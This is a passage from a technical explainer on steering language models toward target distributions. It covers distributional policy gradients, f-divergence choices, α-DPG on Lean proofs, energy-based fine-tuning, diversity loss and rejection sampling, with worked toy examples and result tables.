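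A reward with a given β acts like virtual evidence, in which only a likelihood ratio is known. It fixes the ratio, here 12.5, so the final share depends on the prior. A moment constraint instead fixes the final share, and the ratio needed to reach it depends on the prior. Applying the constraint to a model that is already balanced therefore changes nothing, whereas applying the same tilt again would unbalance it.

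Korbak and colleagues left reward-based methods out of their distributional tasks because they considered such methods unequipped for them. They therefore didn't test whether penalised reinforcement learning would do as well with the fitted λ as its reward.

### Training towards the target

Fitting λ completes the target, but sampling from it is as hard as for any other energy-based model. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* introduced the algorithm that Khalifa and colleagues adapted, the distributional policy gradient. It minimises forward KL:

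KL(p‖π_θ) = Σ p(x) log p(x) − Σ p(x) log π_θ(x)

Only the second sum depends on the weights θ, so the direction that reduces the divergence is Σ p(x) ∇log π_θ(x). Here ∇log π_θ(x) is the direction in which a small change in the weights raises the log-probability of x fastest. If samples from p were available, this would be ordinary supervised training on them. Instead, the algorithm samples from some other distribution q, called the proposal, and corrects for the difference. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) gives

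Σ p(x) ∇log π_θ(x) = (1/Z) E_q[ (P(x)/q(x)) ∇log π_θ(x) ]

The correction is valid as long as q can produce every text that p can. The factor 1/Z only rescales each step, so the algorithm can omit it. At each step, it samples a text from q, computes the importance weight P(x)/q(x), and raises the text's log-probability in proportion to that weight.

Training begins with the reference model as the proposal. For the biographies, this gives weights of 12.5 and 1, so every sample is useful. But if every text must contain the word "Wikileaks", which GPT-2 used in about 8 of 100,000 texts, a text with the word has a weight of 1 and any other has a weight of 0. Only about one sample in 12,500 then yields a useful update.

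A better proposal wastes fewer samples, and the model in training gradually becomes one. Using it as the proposal at every step made the original algorithm hard to get to converge, probably because the sampling distribution kept changing. The 2019 version therefore kept q fixed until π_θ predicted held-out data better. Khalifa and colleagues had no held-out data from p, so they replaced q with π_θ whenever KL(p‖π_θ) fell below KL(p‖q). They estimated both from samples already drawn, using Z = E_q[P(x)/q(x)] and

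KL(p‖π) = −log Z + (1/Z) E_q[ (P(x)/q(x)) log(P(x)/π(x)) ]

The first formula gives an unbiased estimate of Z for any valid proposal, so they could pool estimates from throughout training. They compared fixed and adaptive proposals on the words "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", which appeared in roughly one text in 100, 1,000 and 10,000 respectively. The adaptive proposal converged much faster, and its advantage grew as the word became rarer.

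The 2019 experiments checked the importance weighting on 30-digit binary strings that had to contain a fixed pattern. In this simpler setting, it was possible to sample from the target and train on those samples directly. The weighted method's cross-entropy was, on average, within 2% of that from direct training.

### A pseudo-reward with a constant average

When the proposal is the current model, the update becomes (P(x)/π_θ(x)) ∇log π_θ(x). REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, uses an update of the same form, r(x) ∇log π_θ(x). Here the ratio P(x)/π_θ(x) replaces the reward r(x), but it is a pseudo-reward because it changes whenever the model does.

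The algorithm does not maximise this pseudo-reward, because its average is the same for every model that can produce all the texts in the target. The average is Σ π_θ(x) P(x)/π_θ(x), which simplifies to Σ P(x) = Z.

Korbak and colleagues explain the difference through the gradient. When a reward depends on the model, training affects the average reward by changing which texts the model produces and by changing the reward for each text. The distributional policy gradient includes only the first effect. Including the second would cancel the update exactly, because the average pseudo-reward is constant. The KL-penalised reward also depends on the model, but there the second effect is zero, so ordinary policy-gradient training can treat it as a reward.

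In the toy world, when the goal is to produce C or D half the time, the reference model's pseudo-rewards are 1 for A and B and 4 for C and D, with an average of 1.6. As C and D become more common, their pseudo-rewards fall. At the target distribution, all four equal 1.6, so no text has an advantage over another. Maximising the average of P(x) itself would instead lead the model to produce only C, which has the largest weight.

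Even at the target, each sampled text still gets an update proportional to 1.6, which raises its probability. These updates cancel on average but not completely in a finite batch, so the model keeps moving at random. Korbak and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, weighting each update by P(x)/π_θ(x) − Z. The baseline doesn't change the average update, because Σ π_θ(x) ∇log π_θ(x) is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. But it makes every individual update zero at the target.

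The baseline also lets the model learn from samples that fail the constraint. Suppose half of a model's texts contain a required word, and these texts occur in the right proportions relative to each other. A text with the word has a pseudo-reward of 2Z, and a text without it has a pseudo-reward of 0 and so contributes nothing to the update. Subtracting the baseline Z changes these values to Z and −Z, so sampling a text without the word now lowers that text's probability.

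The usual baseline in reinforcement learning is the average reward, which developers must re-estimate as the model changes. Here the baseline is Z, which stays the same throughout training, so its estimate can keep improving. When the samples come from a separate proposal distribution q, the baseline becomes Zπ_θ(x)/q(x), which also leaves the average update unchanged.

Korbak and colleagues tested the baseline on ten tasks with GPT-2 small (117 million parameters). The baseline lowered the variance of the gradient estimates and made small batches usable. In one task, every text was supposed to contain the word "amazing". With the baseline and batches of 256 texts, the word appeared in half of the model's output after 1 million samples, while batches of 2,048 needed 4 million. With batches of 256 and no baseline, the share of output containing the word never reached half.

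### What happened on GPT-2

These experiments used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, so they are mainly of historical interest. They are still useful because the experimenters knew the target distribution and could measure how far each trained model was from it.

Khalifa and colleagues tested distributional control on 17 pointwise tasks. Nine required a particular word, four required any word from a topic list, and four required a classifier to give the text a certain label, such as "very positive". They compared distributional control with REINFORCE and with a KL-penalised version of PPO, the algorithm that early RLHF systems used. REINFORCE quickly satisfied the constraints but moved far from GPT-2, and its texts became repetitive; one read "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance". Penalised PPO satisfied the constraints slightly more often than distributional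 control, but its training was less stable and its output less diverse. Distributional control stayed closest to GPT-2 and came closest to the filtered target.

The forward-KL comparison favours distributional control because only that method is trained to match the filtered distribution, while penalised PPO is trained towards a tilted one. The repetition in PPO's output is stronger evidence against it. On the "very positive" task, Khalifa and colleagues drew 10,000 texts from the PPO-trained model and found 4,418 copies of one sentence, a thank-you for supporting journalism, and 3,560 copies of another.

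The penalised objective doesn't easily explain these copies. The reward was either 1 or 0, so the tilted distribution keeps all the very positive texts in their original proportions. For one sentence to make up 44% of the optimum, it would have to make up at least 44% of GPT-2's own very positive texts. This is implausible, especially since the examples that Khalifa and colleagues give from distributional control each appeared only once in 10,000 samples. Most likely, premise 2 failed, and training did not bring the model close to its optimum. A third comparison used the weight P(x) as the reward for REINFORCE. As in the toy world, the model collapsed onto a single text, which made up all 10,000 samples.

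The biography experiments tested distributional goals, both alone and with pointwise ones. The results below are those in the paper's table.

| Goals set together | Feature | Goal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of women | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four professions | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
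| Only sports, half women | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| Only science, half women | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

In their main text, Khalifa and colleagues give slightly different figures, 35.6% for women and 20.3% for science. In both sets, the method moved every feature toward its goal but often missed it by a wide margin. They describe the four profession results as close to what they wanted, but science reached only half its goal.

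The loose tolerance for λ may explain some of the shortfall for women, but it can't explain why a quarter of the biographies meant to be about science were about something else. On the 17 pointwise tasks, training stopped after 30,000 steps while the average success rate was still rising. Khalifa and colleagues also tried training without importance weighting. They spent about 48 hours sampling a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", and trained the model on most of them with ordinary supervision. The version that best predicted the held-out texts used the word only 56% of the time, and further training raised that share only through overfitting. This suggests that part of the gap arises because autoregressive models struggle to meet strict requirements.

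Forward KL also gives little indication of this kind of miss. Suppose a model has the right proportions within each group but writes about women 36.7% of the time instead of 50%. Its forward KL to the target is only about 0.04, compared with 0.65 for the reference model. For the "Wikileaks" task, the reference model's forward KL is 9.4. A model that used the word in half of its texts, again in the right proportions, would reduce this by more than 90%, to 0.69, even though the other half would still fail. Other divergences penalise such failures differently.

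### Matching the features of reference answers

Choosing features by hand limits distributional control to properties that a designer can name. *Energy-based fine-tuning*, a recent method, takes its features from a language model instead. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, freeze a copy of the model before tuning and use the copy's internal activations at three depths as a long list of features. For each prompt, the method tries to make the average features of the model's answers match those of reference answers from the training set.

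For a sampled answer ŷ and a reference answer y, the reward is

2 φ(ŷ)·φ(y) − 2 φ(ŷ)·E[φ(ỹ)]

where ỹ is another answer from the current model and the dot multiplies matching features and adds up the results. The first term rewards resemblance to the reference answer, and the second penalises resemblance to the model's own typical answer. Like the pseudo-reward, this reward falls as the model produces similar answers more often. Once the average features match, the reward for any answer averages zero over the reference answers, so the pressure to change disappears.

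Jelassi and colleagues show that adding a KL penalty to their objective makes its optimum an exponential tilt of the reference model, as with moment constraints. In their experiments, they omit this penalty and aim to match the training data, using the reference model only as the starting point.

They compared energy-based fine-tuning with supervised training on the reference answers and with reinforcement learning that rewarded code for passing its tests. The table gives the best coding results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts held-out reference solutions, so lower is better.

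| Method | Correct at temperature zero | At least one of 16 samples correct | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| Supervised | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 |
| Energy-based | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 |

Energy-based fine-tuning slightly outperformed reinforcement learning without checking whether any answer was correct, and it predicted reference solutions better than supervised training did. However, reinforcement learning that started from a supervised model got 52.9% of single sampled answers right, compared with 51.0% for energy-based fine-tuning. On raw code, which had no tests to provide a reward, energy-based fine-tuning raised accuracy at temperature zero to 54.8%, compared with 50.4% for supervised training.

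Conditioning a model on "the code passes its tests", or tilting it towards passing at any positive β, can only raise the probability of a passing solution. If the held-out solutions pass their tests, a model updated this way should therefore predict them at least as well as before. But cross-entropy more than doubled after reinforcement learning, so the training did not closely approximate the kind of update that the conditioning view describes for this model.

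The reason energy-based tuning works is less clear. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that the features capture meaning, yet a feature network with random weights performed only modestly worse. Removing the step that rescales correlated features hurt performance more. The gains held for models of up to 7 billion parameters, the largest they tried, but each update takes longer than in supervised training. Training also used continuations of only eight tokens. The better feature match persisted in longer completions, but they have yet to test training on long ones.

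## How the choice of divergence changes the trained model

If a model omits a required word from half its texts but otherwise keeps the right proportions, its forward KL to the filtered target is only 0.69, while its reverse KL is infinite. Minimising forward KL can therefore leave different faults in a model than minimising reverse KL. Go and colleagues built f-DPG, a method that can minimise either of these and many other divergences, and used it to compare the resulting models on the same targets.

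### One family of divergences

Each f-divergence starts from a convex function f with f(1) = 0. For a model π_θ and a target p,

D_f(π_θ‖p) = Σ p(x) f(π_θ(x)/p(x))

Texts that the model and the target make equally likely have a ratio of 1 and contribute nothing. By Jensen's inequality, the sum is never below f(1), so the divergence is never negative. If the target excludes a text that the model can produce, the ratio is infinite. For such texts, the definition adds a direct penalty equal to their total probability under the model multiplied by f′(∞), the slope that f approaches at large ratios.

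| Divergence | f(t) | f′(∞) | Value when half the texts lack the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t | 0 | 0.69 |
| Reverse KL | t log t | ∞ | ∞ |
| Total variation | abs(1 − t)/2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Jensen–Shannon | t log[2t/(t+1)] + log[2/(t+1)] | log 2 | 0.43 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of texts. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the sum of the KL divergences of each distribution from the average of the two, though some authors halve this sum.

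### One gradient for the whole family

A standard language model gives every text some probability, so we can differentiate the sum term by term. By the chain rule, the gradient of p(x) f(π_θ(x)/p(x)) is f′(π_θ(x)/p(x)) ∇π_θ(x). Since ∇π_θ(x) equals π_θ(x) ∇log π_θ(x), the sum becomes an average over the model's own texts:

∇D_f(π_θ‖p) = E_πθ[ f′(π_θ(x)/p(x)) ∇log π_θ(x) ]

Go and colleagues prove that this also holds where p(x) is zero, if f′ is given the value f′(∞) there. Reducing the divergence means stepping against the gradient, so the update looks like REINFORCE with the pseudo-reward −f′(π_θ(x)/p(x)). Computing this pseudo-reward requires an estimate of Z.

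Adding c(t − 1) to f leaves the divergence unchanged, because π_θ and p both sum to 1, but it shifts every pseudo-reward by the same constant. That constant acts as a baseline, so it doesn't change the average update.

With f(t) = −log t, the pseudo-reward is p(x)/π_θ(x), which gives the distributional policy gradient. With f(t) = t log t, it is log[p(x)/π_θ(x)] − 1. Substituting the tilted distribution for p gives

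r(x)/β − log[π_θ(x)/π_ref(x)] − log Z − 1

Dropping the constants and multiplying by β leaves r(x) − β log[π_θ(x)/π_ref(x)], the penalised reward of RLHF. Distributional control and RLHF therefore differ only in f when they have the same target.

### What each divergence rewards

Let u be p(x)/π_θ(x), which is 100 for a text that the model produces 100 times too rarely and 0.01 for one that it produces 100 times too often. The pseudo-rewards in the table are shifted so that a text with the right probability (u = 1) scores zero.

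| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | Forbidden text (u = 0) | u = 0.01 | u = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u − 1 | −1 | −0.99 | 99 |
| Reverse KL | log u | −∞ | −4.61 | 4.61 |
| Total variation | −0.5 or 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log[(1 + u)/2] | −0.69 | −0.68 | 3.92 |

Forward KL responds far more strongly when the model gives a text too little probability than when it gives it too much, which makes its updates noisy. GPT-2 uses the word "amusing" in about 6 of 100,000 texts. If it is trained to include the word in every text, a sampled text containing it initially gets a pseudo-reward of nearly 16,700, and every other text gets −1. Under Jensen–Shannon, these pseudo-rewards are 9.0 and −0.69.

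With reverse KL, the pseudo-reward has no lower bound, so a text that is very unlikely under the target can receive a very large negative value. With total variation, the pseudo-reward is half a point in either direction, whatever the size of the error. This limits the effect of outliers, but it also means that tiny errors still produce pseudo-rewards of that size when the model is already close to the target.

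The Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit, but its pseudo-reward keeps growing with u. *MaD-RL* (2026), which trains language models to match known distributions, notes this and smooths the target slightly to keep the values finite.

### When the choice changes the optimum

If some setting of the weights makes π_θ equal to p, all four divergences are zero there and positive wherever π_θ differs from p. The choice of divergence can then affect how quickly and reliably training reaches p, but not the optimum itself.

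Suppose a model writes two words, each "yes" or "no", and chooses the second without regard to the first. It cannot match a target that is "yes yes" half the time and "no no" half the time. Forward KL is lowest when the model picks each word with equal probability, which covers both target texts but means that half its output is text the target never produces. Reverse KL is finite only if the model always writes "yes yes" or always writes "no no". The minimum is log 2 for both divergences. Total variation is lowest when each word is "yes" with probability 0.71 (or "no", by symmetry).

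Statisticians call forward KL mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a region of high probability. The textbook illustration fits one bell curve to a target with two peaks. In *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025), forward KL gives a wide curve over both peaks, while reverse KL gives a narrow curve over one of them. GX-Chen and colleagues repeat the exercise with a model that can set each probability separately, and minimising either KL then recovers both peaks. Whether training covers both peaks or only one therefore depends on the model's limits as much as on the divergence.

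*TMPO* (2026), a method for tuning diffusion models, gives a stronger argument for forward KL. By Pinsker's inequality, if forward KL is below δ, no probability is wrong by more than √(δ/2), and the paper presents this as a guarantee of diversity that reverse KL cannot offer. However, a reverse KL below δ gives the same bound. The bound is also loose for texts, because a KL of 0.04 allows errors of up to 0.14, and almost any individual text has a much smaller probability than that.

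Supervised training, which minimises forward KL, can cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, which minimises reverse KL. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that one might expect the opposite from the two divergences. It explains that supervised training can pull probability away from old behaviour to cover the new data, while reinforcement learning can shift one part of the distribution and leave the rest alone. The targets also differ, since examples of a new task contain none of the old behaviour, whereas the tilted distribution includes π_ref as a factor.

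The direction of the penalty towards the reference model is a separate choice. GX-Chen and colleagues show that replacing KL(π‖π_ref) in the penalised objective with KL(π_ref‖π) changes the optimum to

β π_ref(x) / (Λ − r(x))

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the toy world with β = 1, this gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.16, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.56, compared with 0.15, 0.24, 0.32 and 0.29 for the tilted distribution. They also prove that training on this objective does not, in general, minimise forward KL to any fixed target. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) tested both penalties on mathematics with a model of 1.7 billion parameters and got better results from the usual one. That result is about the penalty, and says little about which divergence to use for approaching a target.

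### Forward KL beaten at its own measure

Go and colleagues compared the four divergences on thirteen tasks, mostly with the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. The tasks included positive sentiment, required words, gender balance in biographies, faithful summaries and code that compiles. They tuned the training settings for forward KL, which gave it an advantage.

The results on required words were the most surprising. Training with forward KL left models farther from the target than training with any of the alternatives, even when distance was measured by forward KL. On average, the forward-KL models used the required word in 45% of texts, compared with 60% for total variation, 60% for reverse KL and 66% for Jensen–Shannon. Results varied widely, with standard deviations of 9 to 20 percentage points. The researchers attribute forward KL's poor results to noisy pseudo-rewards, which fits the calculation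 for "amusing". Larger batches reduced the noise but did not close the gap.

On the sentiment task, the model trained with reverse KL scored best when measured by reverse KL but badly on the other three divergences. Its texts were the most positive but also the most alike, with a Self-BLEU (a measure of overlap between samples) of 0.70, compared with 0.62 to 0.65 for the other divergences. Jensen–Shannon did best overall on this task. On every task where alignment was plotted against diversity, no other divergence beat it on both.

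As the table of pseudo-rewards would suggest, total variation gave noisy updates and converged poorly on a task where the model started close to its goal. The task was to raise GPT-2's average "regard" score for text about Muslims from 0.385 to 0.568, its score for text about Christians. Averaged across the divergences, training raised the ratio of the two scores from 0.68 to 0.80.

Limited model capacity could explain some of these differences, so they also ran a test with a target the model could certainly represent. They started from a GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it back towards the original GPT-2, which has the same architecture. Forward KL still lagged, and its total variation distance even grew, so its trouble in this setting came from optimisation. Reverse KL lost much of its diversity early on, then recovered and converged to the target.

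On the sentiment task, the ordering of the divergences did not change as model size rose from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Go and colleagues expect it to persist in larger models, but a model with 1.5 billion parameters is far too small to establish that for current models.

### Filtering proofs with α-DPG

Kruszewski and colleagues applied the same approach to a 7-billion-parameter model that writes formal proofs. Their target for each problem is the filtered distribution, which removes the proofs that Lean rejects and keeps the rest in their original proportions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a checker supplies a reward of 1 or 0, has nearly the same target when β is small and positive. But its gradient adds a reward term multiplied by 1/β to a penalty term without that factor. As β falls, the reward term increasingly outweighs the penalty, so the objective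 does less to preserve diversity even as its optimum gets closer to the filtered distribution.

In the toy world, that pressure weakens as β shrinks. If C and D are the acceptable texts and β = 0.1, the filtered distribution has a J of 0.839, while a model that always produces C has 0.810. At β = 0.001, the gap is only 0.0003, so a model that never produces D scores almost as well as the optimum, which still produces D a quarter of the time.

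Their method, α-DPG, uses a family of f-divergences with an adjustable number α. Forward KL is the limit at α = 0 and reverse KL the limit at α = 1. Up to a constant factor, the pseudo-reward is

(p(x)/π_θ(x))^(1−α) − 1

The reward for each proof is capped at 10. A wrong proof gets −1 at any α below 1. At α = 0.5, a correct proof gets 9 if the model writes it 100 times less often than the target distribution does, and −0.9 if the model writes it 100 times more often. At α = 0.999, these rewards become 0.005 and −0.005, so the update hardly distinguishes one correct proof from another. Apart from a constant, the update is then ordinary REINFORCE with a reward for correctness.

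They also prove that the divergence splits into two parts. If m is the share of the model's proofs that are correct, and π_c is the model's distribution over those correct proofs alone, then

D_α(π_θ‖p) = (1 − m^α) / [α(1 − α)] + m^α D_α(π_c‖p)

The first part of the divergence penalizes wrong proofs, and the second penalizes wrong proportions among correct proofs. As α approaches 1, the first part grows without limit while the second stays finite. In the paper's small example, the target gives two acceptable outputs 50% each. A balanced model produces each of them 33% of the time, and a lopsided model produces one 80% of the time and the other 10%. Both are wrong the rest of the time. At α = 0, the balanced model is closer to the target, with a divergence of 0.42 against 0.57 for the lopsided model. At α = 0.9, the lopsided model is much closer, with 1.33 against 3.47.

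The main experiment used 10,000 solvable problems from a Lean collection, with 200 held out for testing. Each model generated 256 proofs per test problem. Pass@1 is the average chance that a single proof is correct, and pass@256 is the share of problems with at least one correct proof among the 256. The last column measures the variety of earlier theorems used in the proofs. GRPO and GPG are reinforcement-learning methods, and "pass@k training" rewards success across a group of attempts.

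| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Entropy of theorems used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9% | 87.5% | 4.27 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GPG, β = 0 | 71.8% | 81.0% | 2.54 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
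| α-DPG, α = 0.997 | 72.2% | 83.5% | 2.69 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

Raising α generally increases precision and reduces coverage. At α = 0.25, α-DPG solved the most problems of any method, and at α = 0.997 it beat GPG on both measures. GRPO without a penalty made many problems of medium difficulty easy, but it could no longer solve some problems within 256 attempts that the starting model could. With α = 0.25, that happened to only three problems.

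Some of these gaps are small. The difference between 88.5% and the starting model's 86.5% is four problems out of 200. The evidence also comes from one task and one starting model. Training was unstable at low α (about 0.5 or less) without the cap.

All of the models fell well short of the target. The starting model solved 173 of the 200 problems at least once, so every sample from the filtered distribution on those problems would be a correct proof. Pass@1 would then be at least 86.5%, but the best model reached only 72.2%. The problems were held out from training, so imperfect generalisation may account for part of the shortfall.

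### Does the target or the training lose diversity?

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that when a model cannot match the target distribution exactly, the loss of diversity comes from the divergence, not the target. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the target is often the cause, because even a model that matched it perfectly would have little diversity.

For graded rewards, the four-text example supports GX-Chen and colleagues. At β = 0.1, the tilted distribution gives D a probability above 99.9%, so a model that reaches this optimum will produce almost nothing but D, whichever divergence was used to train it. At β = 1, tilting instead increases diversity, raising the distribution's entropy from 1.14 to 1.35, because the reward favours texts that were initially rare.

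*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same kind of optimum. It proves that a KL penalty keeps every option's probability above zero and infers that the model cannot collapse. The proof is correct but gives little practical protection, because at β = 0.1 text A keeps a probability of about one in a trillion.

With pass-or-fail rewards, the example supports the opposite conclusion. If the checker accepts both C and D, their ratio stays at three to one for any positive β. GX-Chen and colleagues still consider this a flaw in the target when the original ratio is extreme, because a correct answer that the reference model rarely gives will remain rare. The disagreement is partly about what "diversity" means. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution diverse only if all high-reward texts have high probability, whereas Kruszewski and colleagues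 want to preserve the diversity the reference model already has.

One of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments suggests that training can fail too. They asked a 3-billion-parameter model for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave both answers the same reward. All but one of the runs with ordinary penalties collapsed onto a single answer, mostly 1, which the original model preferred. The optimum keeps the original model's ratio between the two answers, so a run that collapses onto the less likely one has clearly missed it. The weak pressure at small β could explain this. If the original model gave each answer half the time, always answering 1 would lower J by only 0.007 at β = 0.01, and random variation between batches could easily outweigh that.

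The Lean results also isolate the effect of the divergence less cleanly than Kruszewski and colleagues imply. GRPO and GPG ran with β = 0, so they had no unique target to approximate. Raising β to 0.1 in GRPO increased pass@256 from 81% to 87%, closing most of the gap to the best α-DPG model. At that β, the tilted distribution puts more than 99% of its probability on correct answers even for a problem that the starting model solves once in 100 attempts, so it is nearly the same as the filtered distribution. Reverse KL towards the tilted target gave 60.7% and 87.0%, and forward KL towards the filtered target gave 61.8% and 88.0%. The direction of KL seems to have made little difference here, although GRPO's usual way of adding the penalty does not optimize J exactly.

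Comparing the α-DPG runs with one another is fairer, because they share a target and only α changes. Coverage fell from 88.0% at α = 0 to 81.5% at α = 0.999, so the divergence does matter. But near α = 1 the update barely depends on the proportions among correct proofs, much as in reinforcement learning when β is close to zero. Diversity suffers in both cases because the objective barely rewards it. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest raising α gradually during training to test whether the training path or the final optimum causes the loss of diversity, but they have not yet done so.

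GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the target and leaves the divergence alone. Their method, MARA, picks one good text z as an anchor and gives every text x above a reward threshold the new reward

r(z) + β log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(x)]

This makes all texts above the threshold equally likely at the optimum. With C as the anchor and β = 0.1, C and D each have a probability of almost exactly one half. In the experiment with integers, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On creative questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the best version of MARA averaged 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 4.0 under GRPO, but a measure of variety in meaning did not improve.

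MARA fits the conditioning view badly. Bayes' rule would give its target only if the likelihood of each good text were inversely proportional to the text's prior probability. Ordinary evidence, such as a checker's verdict on a proof, does not depend on how often the model would have written the text.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also changes the target, by dividing each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing that outcome. If training treats each ratio as a fixed number, the update is the distributional policy gradient with the reward itself as the unnormalised target. Without a penalty, the optimum for the toy world gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, regardless of their probabilities under the reference model.

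### Squared log-ratio losses

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are models trained to produce objects with probabilities proportional to a given reward. For a model that writes text in a fixed order, one of their standard losses is

L(x) = ( log Z_φ + log π_θ(x) − log P(x) )²

where Z_φ is a learned estimate of Z. The loss is zero for every text exactly when π_θ equals p and Z_φ equals Z. Its gradient with respect to θ is

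2 ( log π_θ(x) + log Z_φ − log P(x) ) ∇log π_θ(x)

If the texts come from the current model, the terms that don't depend on x average to zero, leaving twice the gradient of reverse KL. The loss can also use texts from other sources without changing its optimum, provided that the model can represent the target p and the texts cover everything p allows. If the model can't represent p, the trained model depends on where the texts come from.

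FlowRL (2025) applies a loss of this type to language models that reason through problems. Penalised reinforcement learning already matches a distribution, although the FlowRL paper presents matching a distribution of rewards as an alternative to maximising reward. When the samples come from the current model and the target is the same, the two methods have the same average gradient, apart from FlowRL's adjustments for text length and outdated samples. If FlowRL produces more diverse answers than a method with β = 0, the likely reason is that its target has some diversity, since its divergence is the usual one.

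### What f-GRPO aims at

*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses an f-divergence to separate the model's answers with above-average reward from those with below-average reward. Unlike f-DPG, which measures the distance from the model to a target, f-GRPO measures the divergence between these two groups and does not aim at the tilted distribution.

Their analysis assumes unlimited samples and finds the exact optimum of each round of training. With their standard choices of f, each round's optimum keeps only the texts that scored above the previous model's average, in the same proportions as in the reference model. The reference model's average reward in the toy world is 0.75, so the first round removes A and leaves B, C and D with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This raises the average to 1.5, so the second round removes B. The average is then 2.25, so the third round removes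 C and leaves only D.

This happens at any positive β, whereas the tilted distribution at β = 1 gives D a probability of only 0.29. Haldar and colleagues prove in general that the model's average reward rises to the maximum. They also report that f-GRPO outperforms GRPO on mathematical reasoning, which is consistent with f-GRPO optimizing reward more aggressively. With pass-or-fail rewards, the first round removes every failing text and keeps the relative proportions of the rest, and the ideal version of f-GRPO stops at this filtered distribution.

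## Sampling from the target by rejection

Training a model towards a target leaves a gap, whichever divergence the training minimises. Rejection sampling leaves none and doesn't touch the weights. For a pass-or-fail requirement, it means discarding every text that fails. For a graded reward, the sampler discards texts at random and spares high-scoring ones more often:

1. Generate a text x from the reference model.
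2. Accept it with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward of any text the model can produce.
3. After a rejection, discard x and start again.

The proof that accepted texts follow the tilted distribution takes two lines. A single attempt generates x and accepts it with probability

π_ref(x) exp((r(x) − r_max)/β) = P(x)/exp(r_max/β)

Summing over all texts gives the acceptance rate, Z/exp(r_max/β). Dividing the first quantity by the second leaves P(x)/Z, which is p(x).

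In the toy world with β = 1, the sampler accepts A 5% of the time, B 14%, C 37% and D always. The overall acceptance rate is Z/e³, or about 17%, so each accepted text takes 5.9 attempts on average. These acceptance probabilities equal the likelihoods of the optimality event O after the maximum reward is subtracted from each reward. The sampler therefore conditions on an actual event, a weighted coin landing heads. Premise 2 of the conditioning view is that the tuned model ends up close to the tilted distribution, and here the accepted texts follow that distribution exactly. Whether the coin landing heads is evidence of anything still depends on where the reward came from.

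### What exactness costs

The average number of attempts per accepted text is exp(r_max/β)/Z, which is also the largest value of p(x)/π_ref(x). KL(p‖π_ref) is the average of the logarithm of that ratio under p, and an average can't exceed the maximum. The sampler therefore needs at least exp(KL(p‖π_ref)) attempts. A filter reaches this minimum, because all the surviving texts have the same ratio, 1/Z. A graded reward usually costs more:

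| β | Acceptance rate | Attempts per text | exp(KL(p‖π_ref)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 1.2 | 1.004 |
| 2 | 36% | 2.8 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 17% | 5.9 | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 7.7% | 13.0 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 5.0% | 20.0 | 20.0 |

In the toy world, rejection sampling needs at most 20 attempts on average, because the best text has a probability of 1 in 20. Real texts have no such low limit. If each token adds 0.1 to the KL divergence, a text of 100 tokens has a divergence of 10 and needs at least 22,000 attempts on average, and a text of 200 tokens needs nearly 500 million.

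Importance sampling, which keeps every sample and weights it, has the same problem. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, cite a theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence from the target to the proposal.

### When nobody knows the highest reward

r_max is 1 for a checker that returns 1 or 0, but nobody knows the highest score that any text could get from a learned reward model. If the guess is too high, the accepted texts still follow p, but sampling is slower. In the toy sampler, using 5 instead of 3 lowers the acceptance rate to 2.3%.

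Guessing too low is worse, because it goes unnoticed. Suppose the designer has never seen D and sets r_max to 2. The formula then gives D an acceptance probability above 1, which the sampler has to treat as 1. Among accepted samples, the four texts have probabilities of 0.18, 0.29, 0.40 and 0.13, so D appears with probability 0.13 instead of 0.29. The acceptance rate also rises to 38%, which looks like an improvement.

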